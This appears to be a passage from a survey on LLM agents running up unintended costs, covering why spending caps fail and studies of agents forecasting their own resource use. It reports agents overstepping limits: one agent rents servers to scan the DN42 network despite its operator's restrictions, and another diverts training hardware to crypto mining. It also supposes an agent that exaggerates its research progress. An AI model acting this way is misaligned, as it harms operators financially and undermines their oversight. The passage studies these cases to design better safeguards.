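*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents ran up unintended costs. The cases come from 21 software projects for building agents, and Khan quotes a public GitHub report for each. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another lost $235 in four days to a coding agent that got stuck in a loop while compacting its record of the conversation. Another 47 entries, including requests for a spending limit that didn't exist, describe missing safeguards but no confirmed overrun.

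The catalogue doesn't measure how often agents overspend, because nobody counted the runs that went well. Khan started with popular projects, kept those that offered a spending option or had a report about runaway costs, and searched their reports for words like "budget" and "infinite loop". As a check, Khan took a second sample of 20 popular projects without using those keywords, and found possible cases in 12 of them. But only one person read these reports, and a project with ten million successful runs counts the same as one with a thousand. The number of cases rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but there were also far more agents by then.

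A second reader independently labelled 113 entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests, and agreed with the first reader on 101 of them. Two people who assigned these labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree about 35% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.837

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the readers sorted the entries by cause instead, kappa was only 0.44, so Khan's counts for each cause are rough. The count of 63 confirmed cases comes from a separate sorting that doesn't match the four labels, so the high kappa doesn't directly support that count.

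### How money gets past a limit

#### No cap on money

Some projects had no limit on total spending, and others limited only the number of steps. A step limit is a poor substitute because an agent usually sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 210,000 tokens over 20 steps and 820,000 over 40. Khan tested several common tools on a task that made the agent keep retrying, with a budget of about half a cent. Agents with only a step limit spent up to 14 times the budget.

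The largest group in the catalogue, 27 of the 110 entries, is agents that kept retrying something. A price per attempt would have stopped many of them, if they learned from failure. Suppose an agent initially thinks a method's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt works is 1/(n + 2). If success is worth $1 and each attempt costs 5 cents, the agent should give up after 18 failures, having spent 90 cents.

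#### A cap that acts too late

Many tools track spending but check the total only after each call to the model. Suppose the cap is 2 cents and the agent has spent 1.9. It is still under the cap, so it makes another call, which costs a cent. The tool detects the overrun only after the agent has spent 2.9 cents.

Khan tested five common set-ups with a 2-cent cap. Three limited the number of steps, and two checked spending afterwards. Each overspent in all 30 of its runs, while Khan's own tool, which checks before each call, never did. Because Khan had turned off the model's usual randomness, the 30 runs in each set were almost identical and amount to little more than one demonstration. Khan's tool also stayed within the cap in all 160 runs of a more varied test.

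A spending limit that is checked too late allows one extra call. This matters little if calls are small, but one monitoring component in the catalogue used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

A program that checks spending in advance estimates the most a call could cost, sets that amount aside, and returns what the call doesn't use. The estimate has to be high, so some of the budget goes unspent. In one trial with a cap of 5 cents, the agent completed 22 tasks and refused 18. Each task cost about 0.18 cents, but the program set aside about 1 cent before starting one. The program stopped with 0.96 cents left, enough for five more tasks at their actual cost.

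#### Reasoning that nobody counted in advance

Setting money aside works only if the program can calculate the most a call could cost. Providers charge for the hidden text that reasoning models write as well as for their answers. Khan says that the usual limit on the length of an answer doesn't cover this text. If a program sets aside enough for 1,000 tokens and the model also writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the output costs 11 times the amount set aside. Early estimates of hidden reasoning have been wrong by a factor of ten.

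Here the program has left a resource out of its budget, like a designer who counts an agent's experiments but not its computation. Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning, with the program's estimate as a backup. The provider can count hidden tokens as the model produces them.

#### Helpers that draw on one budget at once

When an agent divides a task among several helpers, a single shared budget should prevent each helper from spending the whole amount. This can still fail if the helpers check the budget at the same moment. Khan tested this with three helpers, a budget of 60 units, and a cost of 23 units for each helper's call. A unit is a thousandth of a cent.

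1. The first helper checks the budget, finds 60 units and starts its call.
2. While it waits for the reply, the second and third helpers check. Nobody has recorded any spending yet, so they also find 60 units and start.
3. All three calls finish, and the total comes to 69 units.

The standard fix is a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check the budget and set money aside. Khan's program set aside 31 units for each call. After the first helper set aside its 31, only 29 units were left, so the other two helpers could not start.

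| How the helpers shared the budget | Budget | Helpers that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| A separate share for each | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| A separate share for each | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The overrun here is only 9 units, but it grows with the number of helpers. A hundred helpers making the same mistake would spend 2,300 units from a budget of 60. Khan built the test to reproduce the fault, so it shows how the fault works but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

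Separate shares need no lock, but they can waste the budget. If three helpers split 60 units, each gets 20, less than the 31 it has to set aside, so none can start. Khan's tool, written in Rust, uses separate shares and rejects a program that would let two helpers hold the same money. With a single agent, a four-line counter in the more common language Python did just as well. The Rust tool's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

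### An agent sent to map a hobby network

The case closest to runaway information gathering involved DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the technology that connects large parts of the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes it from the perspective of the network's members, not the agent's operator.

On 9 May 2026, an agent asked the network's administrators to register it, explaining that its user wanted it to get fully connected and index the network. Its instructions barred it from writing code in shared repositories, so it asked the administrators to do that part. It had to finish by the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, would expire. The administrators told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

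The agent later submitted its own registration request and set up servers on AWS for the scan. Members of the network argued with it, tried to make it waste outgoing traffic, and set "tarpits" for it, websites that keep producing new pages to trap automated visitors. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

The agent was following an instruction, so the case is not evidence of curiosity. But its task was to find things out, and the case illustrates several of the problems that theorists describe. For example, a tarpit is a deliberately built version of the noisy television problem, because its pages are always new but a visitor learns nothing about the network from them.

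The question also had a finite answer, but that did little to limit the resources the agent might use. Part of the discussion was about how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2^120 addresses. At a billion addresses a second, a full scan would take about 4 × 10^19 years, roughly 3 billion times the age of the universe. Listing the network's active routers would have been a much smaller task. One member pointed out that people could already browse the registry through existing services. An agent that ranked its options by information per dollar would have started with those services.

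The operator's limits failed to control the agent's spending. The ban on writing code didn't stop the agent from renting servers. The expiry date limited how long it could spend money but not how fast, and gave it a reason to finish quickly. If it ran up the whole bill in those 24 hours, it spent an average of $272 an hour.

A hard cap on the account would have been the simplest protection. In September 2026, AWS introduced a limit for new users that halts a project when its spending reaches a chosen amount, starting at $20 a month (Markovic, 2026, *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions*). At $272 an hour, the agent would have reached $20 in less than five minutes. A cap checked against the bill only once an hour could still have let the agent spend $272. The new sign-up process also lets coding agents set permissions, so an operator would have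 to make sure the agent couldn't raise the limit itself.

Caps on other resources would not have helped. In December 2026, AWS previewed dollar limits on the use of AI models through its Bedrock service, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Such a limit covers an agent's spending on AI models, but not on the servers it rents for scanning. A cap on bills also doesn't cover hardware the agent can already use, such as the training hardware that an agent called ROME diverted to mining cryptocurrency.

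### Whether agents know what they will spend

A spending cap stops an agent after it has used the money. An agent that could predict failure would stop sooner, and a sensible stopping rule depends on such predictions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five leading models can predict failure. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required searching for information, repairing real software, and managing a simulated warehouse.

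The researchers first let each agent finish its task without a limit and recorded what it used. Then they showed the same model the record up to each step and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. For successful runs, a range that contained the true amount scored

1 − (width of the range / true amount remaining)

with a minimum of zero, and a range that missed the true amount scored nothing. If the agent really needed another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7, while a forecast of 1,100 to 1,200 would score zero.

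Skill at a task was only weakly correlated with skill at forecasting the resources it would use. The correlation was about 0.35, but this figure is only a rough guide because the paper applies it to the accuracy of the predicted ranges in one place and to predictions of success in another. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true amount.

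In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated how much more it would need more often than it overestimated it. On runs that would fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They typically predicted failure only in the last fifth of the budget.

An agent that applies a penalty to each step would therefore tend to continue too long, because it weighs the penalty for the next step against an overestimated chance of success. Designers who ask such an agent how large a budget it needs will tend to get too low a figure, followed by requests for more. On the warehouse task, extrapolating from past spending often predicted the remaining cost in money about as well as the models did. A designer could do that calculation outside the agent, where the agent's overestimates can't affect it.

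Even poor forecasts were useful for deciding when to stop a run. When Lin and colleagues ended runs that the model had labelled impossible, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving across all runs is smaller. If half of the runs fail and all are equally long, it would be 14% to 32%.

Training helped more with predicting failure than with predicting resource use. After a small model trained on examples, its accuracy at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training by trial and error, at most 47% of its predicted ranges for resource use contained the true amount. Trial and error without the examples failed completely. For now, an agent's forecast is a reasonable signal to stop early but a poor basis for setting the budget.

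### When the budget holds but the agent wastes it

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave each agent a budget of 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and reused input counting a tenth. Calls the agent made to its own model also counted toward the budget. The agent could check what was left at any time, and a program outside the agent ended the run as soon as the agent reached either limit.

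The agents had to answer between 2.6 and 5.6 million similar questions, such as whether a product matched a shopper's search. The budget was less than two tokens per question, so they could not ask the model about every item. An agent had to use part of its budget to find a method that needed fewer tokens, such as a short program or a small trained model, and then apply it to all the questions.

In 48 of 60 runs, the agent's answers were clearly worse than those the same model gave when researchers asked it about items one at a time. In 31 runs, they were also worse than the better of two simple baselines. For both baselines, the researchers used the same number of tokens to label randomly chosen items with a cheap model, then trained a small model on the labels.

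| Model | Average spending per run | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $29.02 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $11.92 | 37% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | $11.73 | 6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | $0.81 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.22 | 5% |

In the last column, 0% means answers that carry no information about the questions and 100% means perfect answers. GPT 5.6 Sol spent 14 times as much as GLM 5.3 Flash and achieved far less. On one task, deciding whether a language model had written a document, it got the same score as an agent that submits nothing. We would expect that score if it ran out of budget before writing down its answers, though other failures could also produce it.

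The token budget worked as a limit and encouraged agents that planned well to be economical. On the shopping task, Opus 5 kept about 82% of its usual accuracy for $26, while asking it about every item would have cost an estimated $17,273. But average spending ranged from 22 cents to $29, a factor of 132, even though every agent had the same number of tokens. A limit on spending therefore has to be set in money rather than tokens.

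A smaller budget wouldn't have made the weak agents plan better. Designers could instead have reserved part of the budget for applying the method, as the satisficing cloud operator reserves some of each resource. They could also have required the agent to write down a rough answer to every question before trying to improve any of them. Extra resources help an agent that plans badly more than one that plans well, so better planning might reduce an agent's reason to ask for more.

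An agent trying to discover something new can also spend money on experiments and learn little from them. Suppose a company asks an agent to invent a better way to train models. The agent spends thousands of dollars on experiments, finds almost nothing, and writes reports that exaggerate its progress.

A budget would limit the loss but wouldn't show when the experiments had stopped being useful. A price per experiment could show this only if someone compared it with a trustworthy measure of progress. If the agent weighed each experiment's cost against the gains it reported itself, it would have a reason to keep spending. Designers would do better to test each new method on a problem the agent can't see, and to end the project when further experiments no longer improve the score on that problem enough to justify their cost.
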